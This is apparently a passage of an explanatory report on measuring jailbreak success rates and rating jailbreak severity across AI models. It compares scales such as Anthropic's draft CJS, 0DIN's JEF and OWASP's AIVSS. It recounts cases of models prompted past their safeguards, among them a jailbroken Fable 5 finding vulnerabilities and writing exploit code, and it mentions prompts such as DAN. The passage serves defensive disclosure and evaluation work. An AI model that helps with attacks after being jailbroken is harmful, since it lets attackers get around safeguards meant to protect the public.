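The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For success rates of 2% and 5%, *n* is about 590. Larger differences need far fewer attempts, and 20 on each model would usually be enough to tell 2% from 50%.

A few failed attempts are also weak grounds for marking a report as resolved. If a jailbreak works 2% of the time and a filter change does nothing to stop it, a supplier who retests it 100 times still has a 13% chance of seeing no successes. The supplier would need 149 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

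A report should give the number of successes and attempts, not only a percentage. Two successes in 100 attempts are consistent with a true rate from 0.2% to 7.0%, while 12 in 600 narrow the range to 1.0% to 3.5%. The researcher should also choose the number of attempts in advance. Someone who stops at the first success, say on the third attempt, and reports a rate of one in three usually overstates the true rate.

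Nguyen and colleagues recommend recording the model version and settings, the definition of success, the stopping rule and every attempt, including failures. They also recommend that testers try the unmodified request as many times as the jailbreak, because otherwise they may attribute to the jailbreak successes that repetition alone would produce. For example, Chouldechova and colleagues found that unmodified requests, sampled 50 times each at a very high temperature, succeeded 83% of the time on a Llama 2 model. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study reached 88% on the same model, though with a different judge.

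Outside researchers shouldn't be expected to make 590 attempts before reporting anything. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of automated judges by Schwinn and colleagues, left out commercial models partly because harmful queries often got the testers' accounts suspended. A few successes that the supplier can reproduce should be enough to open a case. The supplier can then measure the attack's success rate on its own systems without risking suspension.

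### Who decides what counts as success

Testers usually rely on an automated judge because they have hundreds of answers to check. Nguyen and colleagues tested a translation-based attack on three models and scored the results with three judges. The first judge counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success, and it put the success rate at 96.0%. A trained classifier put it at 62.7%, and a third judge, which checked for specific and convincing answers, put it at 2.7%. On one of the models, 31 of the 50 answers the researchers reviewed only translated the request back into English, so they contained neither a refusal nor any useful help. The classifier's rate wasn't always higher than the third judge's. For another attack, the classifier gave 0% and the third judge gave 37.3%.

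Some of this disagreement is about definitions, because "didn't refuse" and "gave useful help" are different measures. Automated judges also make mistakes. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), they agreed with human labels 69% to 82% of the time in one setting. Schwinn and colleagues collected 6,642 human labels for answers to attacks and found that judges did only slightly better than chance on average. That is a harsh test, since people labelled only answers that another automated judge had already marked as harmful, but reported success rates count those same answers.

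A judge's mistakes matter most when the true rate is low. The rate that a judge reports is, on average:

reported rate = *t* × true rate + *f* × (1 − true rate)

Here *t* is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and *f* is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. If *t* is 90% and *f* is 5%, a true success rate of 2% is reported as 6.7%, and most of the reported successes are false. Repeated attempts at the same request make the error worse. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if *f* is 1%, a judge would report success on about 39.5% of requests after 50 attempts at each, even if the attack never worked.

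Judging errors that differ between models are a particular problem for transferable jailbreaks. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which an attack works half the time on each of two systems and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the reported success rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each. They also cite a study in which judges often labeled Claude 2.1's safe responses as harmful but rarely did so for other models. Before claiming that a jailbreak works better on one company's chatbot than on another's, a researcher should have people check a sample of answers from each.

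### One technique, several rates

Franco used 7,826 harmful requests and counted a success only if at least two of three judges, which were AI models from different companies, agreed. The strongest attack, an automated search that may try many prompts for each request, worked on 11.5% of requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.1% of those to Fable 5. A simpler persuasion attack worked on 3.7% and 0.5%. Opus 4.8 was about twice as vulnerable as Fable 5 to the first attack and about seven times as vulnerable to the second, so a rate on one model can't simply be converted into a rate on another.

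The gaps between companies can be wider. Anthropic reported results for 1,130 prompt injections that testers selected because they transferred well. The chance of success within 15 attempts was 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, 16.5% for Muse Spark, 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The conditions weren't identical, because Anthropic tested its own model without extra safeguards that the other companies' models may have had.

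The table below gives invented success rates for two jailbreaks on the three models from the earlier example, and two ways of reducing each row to one number.

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First jailbreak | 60% | 2% | 1% | 60% | 21% |
| Second jailbreak | 22% | 21% | 20% | 22% | 21% |

The average makes the two jailbreaks look the same, although the first mainly affects Alder and the second affects everyone. The average also depends on which models the researcher tested, so adding three that resist both jailbreaks would halve it without making anyone safer.

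The highest rate is a better guide to the danger for third parties, because a person who can use all three chatbots will choose the weakest. But it would mislead Birch's customers, for whom the second jailbreak is about ten times as likely to work as the first. The highest rate also tends to rise by chance alone as researchers test more models. If a jailbreak had a true success rate of 2% on each of five models and a researcher made 100 attempts on each, the highest observed rate would be 4% or more about half the time.

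Listing each model's success rate separately avoids these problems. It also suits the CVE program's preference for separate IDs, since each record could carry its own rate. 0DIN already publishes separate results for each model. If a database has room for only one rate, the highest is the safer choice, provided that the entry also includes the model and the number of attempts.

### Rates that go out of date

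VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* describes outside tests in which attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 89% of the time at first, but less than 1% of the time within two weeks of patching. A severity score based on the first figure would soon have been far too high, and a customer who saw only the name "GPT-5" couldn't have known which figure applied.

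With an open-weight model such as Cedar, a researcher can name the exact file, and anyone can repeat the test years later. The name of a hosted model refers to more than its weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that the two have identical weights but different safeguards, so a jailbreak might fail on one and work on the other. Anthropic also found that the same model handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where it receives extra safety instructions. A researcher therefore needs to record both the model and how they accessed it.

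A model's safeguards can change while its name stays the same. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card*, a commentary on LessWrong, says that Anthropic had planned to have Fable 5 alter certain queries without telling the user, but dropped the practice within 48 hours after heavy criticism. When Fable 5's filters block a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. If a jailbreak then succeeds, the "affected version" is arguably Opus 4.8, even though the user chose Fable 5.

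Cattell and colleagues noted in 2024 that users can't see the versions of hosted models, and that nobody outside the company can reproduce a flaw once it is fixed. A date is probably the most practical substitute for a version number, as in INCIBE's record for the Proofpoint email filter. A record for a hosted chatbot could include the name of the service, the start and end dates of testing, and how often the jailbreak worked, such as in 12 of 600 attempts.

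A jailbreak's success rate may change after the date it was measured. Cattell and colleagues recommend keeping the evidence for each accepted flaw and retesting the flaw periodically, because a later version can reintroduce it. For a jailbreak that works 2% of the time, each retest would take about 149 attempts, which a supplier could automate. Outsiders would find retesting harder, especially if the record withheld the text of the jailbreak.

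## Severity scales made for jailbreaks

CVSS rates damage to systems, so it leaves out most of what makes one jailbreak worse than another. Several newer scales are meant to measure what a jailbreak helps people do. The main proposal is Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), a draft that Anthropic published in July 2026. It covers only help with cyberattacks, so it has no score for the drug recipe. Anthropic began work on it after a dispute in which the company and the US government had no common way to describe how serious a jailbreak was.

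### The suspension of Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work, under Project Glasswing. SecurityWeek reported that someone claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 with a prompt shortly after the launch, and that Anthropic disputed the claim.

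A separate report had far larger consequences. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of the report and applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June. The controls required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including those inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. The government let some US organisations return to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 was available again the next day.

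During the suspension, Anthropic tested other models on the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. All eight models tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had unlocked only routine defensive work, which Fable 5's filters were blocking as a precaution.

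This is good evidence that Fable 5 gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, though its strength depends on how Anthropic ran the comparison. Recognising a flaw in a short piece of code that someone has singled out is much easier than finding it in a large program, and the announcement doesn't describe what Anthropic gave the other models. The result for the exploit demonstration is more convincing because the flaw is already known by that stage.

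Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. If 1% of attempts got through, someone making 100 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of at least one success. Anthropic expected that any answer that got through would lack the detail an attacker needs. It also reported that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old safeguards, whose bypass had led to the export controls, and the new ones, and found both extraordinarily strong.

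Anthropic concluded that developers had no agreed standard for deciding which jailbreaks were urgent, and governments had none for deciding when to act. It started drafting a shared standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. A shared scale might not have prevented the suspension, but it would have required both sides to state how much they thought the jailbreak helped an attacker.

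### How CJS turns four judgments into a level

CJS has five levels. CJS-0 is informational, and CJS-1 through CJS-4 run from low to critical. Anthropic chooses a level by scoring the jailbreak on four axes.

1. **Capability gain** is how far one successful use of the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information they already have, such as vulnerability scanners and public exploit kits. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a domain expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. If the gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.
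2. **Breadth** is the number of distinct targets, tasks or types of attack on which the same technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
3. **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack, once the attacker knows it.
4. **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score. One that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential, gets 0.

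The first and third axes involve different kinds of expertise. Capability gain depends on whether the output would help a skilled hacker or only a novice. Ease of weaponization depends on how good the attacker has to be at prompting language models. A jailbreak could therefore produce excellent exploits but be so delicate that few people could get it to work.

Reliability affects two of the axes. If a jailbreak produces many exploits and only a few work, the attacker needs expertise to pick them out, which lowers the capability gain. Needing many retries lowers the ease of weaponization. But this axis measures *human* effort, and a script can do the retrying. A jailbreak that works 2% of the time might be almost as easy to use as a reliable one, at least until the supplier closes the account.

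Anthropic adds up the four scores and converts the total into a provisional level. People can then raise the level if they think it understates the danger, but they can't lower it. Anthropic gives three example reasons for raising it. The jailbreak may have produced something dangerous enough to require a response by itself, such as a critical, hard-to-find vulnerability in widely used software. It may exploit a basic ability of the model that will take a long time to fix. Or it may be much worse when combined with other unfixed problems.

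Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it, which may seem odd for a scale based on addition. It makes sense if the axes are themselves logarithmic, like earthquake magnitudes. Suppose each point stands for a threefold increase in danger, and call the four scores *G*, *B*, *W* and *D*:

danger ∝ 3^*G* × 3^*B* × 3^*W* × 3^*D* = 3^(*G* + *B* + *W* + *D*)

Adding a point to any component then triples the danger. A score of zero still leaves some danger, because 3^0 is 1. That is reasonable for discoverability, since a confidential technique can still leak. It would be wrong for capability gain, because a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new isn't dangerous however many people know about it. The rule that stops the scoring at zero gain prevents this error.

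Addition also lets a high score on one axis make up for a low score on another. If the other three axes end at 4, as the capability axis does, a public, easy and broad jailbreak that gives attackers only slight help would total 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13. One that gives experts serious help with many kinds of attack, but is hard to use and still secret, would total 4 + 4 + 1 + 0 = 9. Ranking the first higher is defensible for deciding which to deal with today, but harder to defend as a measure of how much damage each could eventually do. The supplier may raise the second jailbreak's level but can't lower the first's.

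### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic's main worked example uses Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a Java library many programs use for logging. Attackers could run code on a server by getting it to log a particular kind of text. After the flaw became public in December 2021, organisations around the world rushed to fix their software.

In two versions of the example, a hypothetical jailbroken model discovers Log4Shell in December 2021. Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found it then, so the jailbreak is severe. In the third version, a model jailbroken today finds the same flaw, but every scanner now detects it, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

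Log4Shell still has a CVSS base score of 10.0 because CVSS rates the flaw itself, which is as dangerous as ever on a server that nobody has updated. This doesn't conflict with the CJS result, because CJS rates the model's help in finding the flaw, and that help is now worthless. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) supports Anthropic's choice of a moving baseline. The Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, warned that a capability considered advanced today may later become commonplace among defenders.

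A CJS level therefore needs a date and a list of the tools the scorer compared. Without the list, nobody can tell when the level is out of date. The ban on lowering a level presumably applies only within one assessment, since the third version of the example would otherwise be impossible, but the draft sets no schedule for reassessing a jailbreak.

A jailbreak's level can also rise over time. If a confidential jailbreak appears on a public forum, its discoverability jumps from 0 to the maximum. CJS would thus give researchers another reason to publish, besides the one the CVE rules already give them, because a researcher who thought a supplier had rated a jailbreak too low could raise the rating by publishing it.

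If Anthropic's comparison was fair, Amazon's technique is easy to score under the draft. Eight other models could write the exploit demonstration and at least three could find the vulnerabilities, so the gain is zero or close to it. If the gain is zero, breadth and ease of use don't matter. The US government may have used a different baseline or worried about what else the technique would unlock. Those two concerns would fall on separate axes in CJS.

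### The same jailbreak on Alder, Birch and Cedar

CJS was designed around one company's model and has no axis for how many suppliers a jailbreak affects; its breadth axis counts tasks. A technique that got Fable 5 to help with 20 kinds of attack would score high on breadth even if it failed on every other model, while one that worked on ten companies' models but only for a single vulnerability would score 0.

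Breadth in CJS is also narrower than what "universal" usually means. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) gives the example of "Do Anything Now", a prompt that made the original ChatGPT answer almost any restricted question, on subjects from hacking to chemistry. Of these subjects, CJS would count only hacking toward breadth.

Suppose a jailbreak text works on Alder, Birch and Cedar, the three models from the earlier example. Alder is the most capable and, once jailbroken, finds vulnerabilities that no public tool can find. Birch gives some help to novices, but only after many retries. Cedar finds nothing that a free scanner would miss. The table gives invented scores, again assuming that every axis goes up to 4.

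| Axis | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Breadth | 3 | 2 | Not scored |
| Ease of weaponization | 3 | 1 | Not scored |
| Discoverability | 2 | 2 | Not scored |
| **Total** | **12** | **6** | **CJS-0** |

The text is identical in all three columns, but only its discoverability has to be the same. The gain depends on what the model can do, breadth depends on which tasks the model helps with once its safeguards fail, and ease of weaponization depends partly on how often they fail. A CJS level therefore applies to a technique used on a particular model on a given date. This fits the case for separate CVE IDs, because each model's record could carry its own level.

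A second explanation for Cedar's zero is that its weights are public, so an attacker can download the model and train the refusals away. A jailbreak gives the attacker very little beyond that, even if Cedar is good at hacking.

The baseline is harder to define when the same jailbreak works on several strong models. Suppose Alder and Birch were equally good at finding vulnerabilities and the same jailbreak worked on both. Anthropic counts other, weaker AI models among an attacker's existing tools, and the draft adds "comparable publicly deployed resources". If a jailbroken Birch counted as an existing tool, Alder's supplier could report that the jailbreak gave attackers no gain. Birch's supplier could make the same argument about Alder, and the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 for both models. The sensible solution is to compare each model with what attackers could do without that jailbreak,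 but the draft doesn't specify this.

Even then, a scorer has to decide whether to count the help an attacker could get by jailbreaking other models. FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI safeguards, measured how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testing, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for less than $300. An attacker with $300 can realistically use either of the weaker two. If the scorer counted that help as already available, a jailbreak of Fable 5 would add less to what the attacker could do, and Anthropic would get a better score because its competitors' safeguards are weaker.

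Some help with cyber misuse requires no jailbreak. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports tests by the data company Scale AI with 1,849 prompts that asked for such help. The leading open-weight model broke the testers' rules 44% of the time. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the best two were below 1%. These figures measure willingness more than skill, so they don't show that the open model's help was as good as the closed models'. Still, a baseline of only scanners and exploit kits would overstate what a jailbreak adds, because it leaves out the help that open models already give.

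Transfer can matter even when every model gets a low severity level, because if one supplier blocks a jailbreak, people can use it on another supplier's model. People scoring with CJS could consider this when deciding whether to raise a level. A jailbreak that works on many separately trained models may well exploit something basic that will take a long time to fix, which is one of Anthropic's reasons for raising the level. It would be clearer to publish each model's level with a list of all the models tested, including those that resisted.

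### 0DIN, OWASP and Microsoft

The *Jailbreak Evaluation* framework (JEF) from 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme, rates a jailbreak tactic from 0 to 10. Its inputs include the range of models on which the tactic works, called "blast radius", how well the tactic carries over to different forbidden subjects, and how complete the resulting answers are. A transferable jailbreak can therefore get a single score that rises as it works on more models.

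0DIN judges the answers with software that looks for specific content. Its anthrax test gives points for particular technical steps and numerical details, and an answer needs at least 70% to qualify for a bounty. On another test, generic laboratory lists can't reach the pass mark. JEF began with four tests, on methamphetamine, nerve agents, the text of Harry Potter and censorship about Tiananmen Square. 0DIN later expanded it to seven, including ones on fentanyl and anthrax, because attackers kept applying the same technique to new subjects.

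JEF can therefore score the drug recipe, which CJS leaves out and CVSS arguably rates at 0.0. But it would score a complete recipe highly even if the same recipe were on the first page of search results, because it doesn't compare the model's output with other sources. Software that checks for expected steps and numbers can also pass a recipe that wouldn't work. CJS requires a judgment about whether the output is useful, which is a better test but much harder to automate.

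A score that includes reach mixes how bad a jailbreak is with how widely it works, so a tactic that got many models to reproduce a novel might rank close to one that got a single model to give real help with a weapon. The score can also change when 0DIN tests another model, even if the tactic stays the same. 0DIN partly avoids these problems by also publishing results for individual models, so readers can see both how far a tactic spreads and how it did on the model they use. The Claude Opus 4 page on 0DIN's scorecard lists 14 jailbreaks, including some that 0DIN recorded as affecting multiple models. Average ratings for the different categories of tactic range from 1.9 to 3.0 out of 10.

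OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, took a different approach with its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). It is mainly for AI agents and builds on CVSS. Version 0.5, from 2025, rates ten traits of an agent, such as its autonomy, memory and use of tools, at 0, 0.5 or 1 each. The sum of these is the agentic risk score, and the formula is:

AIVSS = (CVSS base score + agentic risk score) ÷ 2 × threat multiplier

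The multiplier reflects how far attackers have got in exploiting the flaw. Under CVSS 4.0, Time Bandit scores 0.0, 6.9 or 8.7, depending on how its effect on integrity is rated. If ChatGPT had an agentic risk score of 2 and the multiplier were 1, AIVSS would give about 1.0, 4.5 or 5.4. Averaging halves the gaps between the scores but does not remove them. For an agent with a risk score of 8 and the same multiplier, the results would be about 4.0, 7.5 and 8.4.

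Because its ten traits describe the product, AIVSS distinguishes a jailbroken customer-service bot from a jailbroken agent with access to a company's production systems, which a CVSS base score may fail to do. But the traits would be the same for a jailbreak that produced swearing and one that produced malware. As with CJS, a transferable jailbreak would get a separate score on each product, and the formula does not include the number of products affected.

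Microsoft's 2023 severity classification for AI systems has no formula. It sorts attacks into broad groups, such as manipulating a model's answers, tampering with the model itself and extracting private information from it, and rates them from low to critical, as Microsoft does for its other software. The rating for manipulated answers depends on how the product uses them. An answer that only the attacker sees rates low, while one that reaches other users or affects decisions about them can rate higher. The drug recipe would rate low, and a prompt injection that steals email would rate much higher. This is simple to apply, but it treats a recipe for a nerve agent like any other text in the attacker's own chat. The classification covers Microsoft's own products, so it doesn't measure how widely a jailbreak works on other suppliers' models.

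| Scale | Main inputs | Result | A jailbreak that works on several suppliers' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CJS draft | Gain over existing tools, breadth of tasks, ease of weaponization, discoverability | Level from 0 to 4 | A separate level for each model |
| 0DIN's JEF | Range of models, range of subjects, completeness of answers | Score from 0 to 10 | One score that rises with reach |
| AIVSS 0.5 | CVSS score, ten traits of the agent, state of exploitation | Score from 0 to 10 | A separate score for each product |
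| Microsoft (2023) | Type of attack and who is affected | Low to critical | Covers Microsoft's products only |

There is no simple way to convert scores between these scales. A confidential jailbreak that gives expert help with hacking on one model could score high on CJS and low on Microsoft's scale. One that gets a dozen models to write out a well-known drug recipe could score high on JEF and have no CJS level.

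### Whether two people would give the same level

A severity scale is only useful for talking to a government or another company if people who apply it separately get similar results. Anthropic's draft doesn't report testing whether they do. Some of the judgments it requires look easy, such as whether a technique is already public. Capability gain is much harder to judge, because raters have to know what existing tools can do, how good the model's output is and how much time it would save an expert.

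A small disagreement about gain can change the rating greatly. Suppose two raters both give a jailbreak 4 on each of the other three axes. One rates the gain at 1 and gets a total of 13 out of 16. The other rates it at 0 and stops at CJS-0. A one-point difference on any other axis would change the total by only one. The Fable 5 dispute was largely about whether the jailbreak gave attackers anything new, so the scale is most sensitive to the question on which Anthropic and the government seem to have disagreed.

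Anthropic and its partners could test this by having raters from several companies, government and outside research groups score the same past jailbreaks independently. They should compare the scores for each axis as well as the final levels, since two raters can reach the same total for different reasons. They should also include some cases with little or no gain, because a set of only serious jailbreaks would miss the most fragile part of the scale.

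Splitting the judgment into parts might also help. Oathout and colleagues recommend scoring the user's request and the model's answer separately, then using both scores to judge how serious a finding is. If a person asks for ransomware and gets a vague outline, raters can agree that the request was very harmful and the answer wasn't, whereas they might disagree over a single score. Scale AI's team also advises testers to settle what counts as a violation before they start, and to have security experts judge whether what an AI agent has built is dangerous. CJS, by contrast, gives the request little weight and combines most of the difficult questions about the answer into one number.

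0DIN's automated checks should give more consistent results, because anyone who runs the same version on the same answer gets the same score. But everyone will get the same wrong score if the software rates a useless recipe as a good one.

### Suppliers as judges of their own failures

Under the draft, Anthropic would usually score jailbreaks of its own models. A supplier that wanted a low severity level could choose a generous baseline and conclude that the jailbreak added nothing to it.

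Anthropic partly addresses this by letting a supplier use its judgment to raise a level, but not to lower it, once the four scores are in. It is also drafting the scale with firms that have reasons to check its work, including Amazon, whose researchers found the bypass. And it has promised to tell government partners quickly about significant jailbreaks and to let them test the new safeguards. These measures make it less likely that a supplier will set the final level dishonestly, but they do little to prevent optimistic scoring at the start. An independent check on capability gain would do more than any rule about the total.

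Outsiders would currently struggle to provide that check. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 before its suspension. The model refused some of their test prompts or passed them to the weaker Opus 4.8, and on ProgramBench this fallback happened 100% of the time. Testers couldn't easily tell which model had answered, so someone scoring a jailbreak of Fable 5 might measure Opus 4.8's abilities by mistake and underestimate the gain. Anthropic now notifies users when it blocks a request, which should reduce the confusion. But to measure the full gain, a rater also needs to know what the model can do without its safeguards, and only Anthropic, the government and the organisations with access to Mythos 5 can readily find out.

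FAR.AI's tests suggest a way around this for at least one axis. An outside group doesn't need the supplier's permission, or its opinion of the result, to measure how much money it takes to break a model's safeguards. A figure in dollars is also easier to compare between companies than a judgment about "ease". It doesn't measure how much an attacker would gain, so it could replace only part of a CJS score.

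A severity scale is useful only if reports reach the people who apply it. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* says developers often provide no clear way to get a jailbreak to the right team, so its authors have had to rely on personal contacts that most researchers lack. It also criticizes Anthropic for having an open channel for reports of cyber jailbreaks but keeping its program for chemical and biological ones closed. It attributes the difference more to outside pressure after the Fable 5 suspension than to the size of the risk. The timing supports this, since Anthropic announced the cyber channel as it brought Fable 5 back. But it also makes sense to treat the two differently, because publishing a software flaw often helps defenders fix it, while nobody can patch the human body against a pathogen in the same way. The criticism is stronger when applied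 to the severity scale. A severity level needn't reveal the jailbreak, so Anthropic could extend the scale's four axes to biology without publishing anything dangerous.

None of the CJS axes measures whether anyone is using the jailbreak, the same weakness that Resilient Cyber identified in CVSS. Discoverability comes closest, but a jailbreak can be public for months without appearing in an attack, and criminals can use one that nobody else knows. Anthropic clearly thinks active use matters, since its example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that someone is using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. It promised to start deploying preliminary mitigations immediately in such a case. For now, evidence of attacks can affect a CJS level only if people choose to raise the level. A separate field for known use, like CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, would let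 a defender see that evidence without working out how it changed the total score.

The proposal, or one much like it, has since spread beyond Anthropic and its partners. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported on 10 November that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a CVSS-style rating system. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble the first three axes of CJS. The company announcements listed in the Forum's *Publications* show Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI acting together from its first year, with Amazon and Meta joining in 2024. If all six backed the system, reports of the same jailbreak on different chatbots would be much easier to compare. However, the companies would still be grading their own products, and a supplier that did not help write the scale could decline to use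 it, much as DeepSeek rejected CERT/CC's view of Inception.
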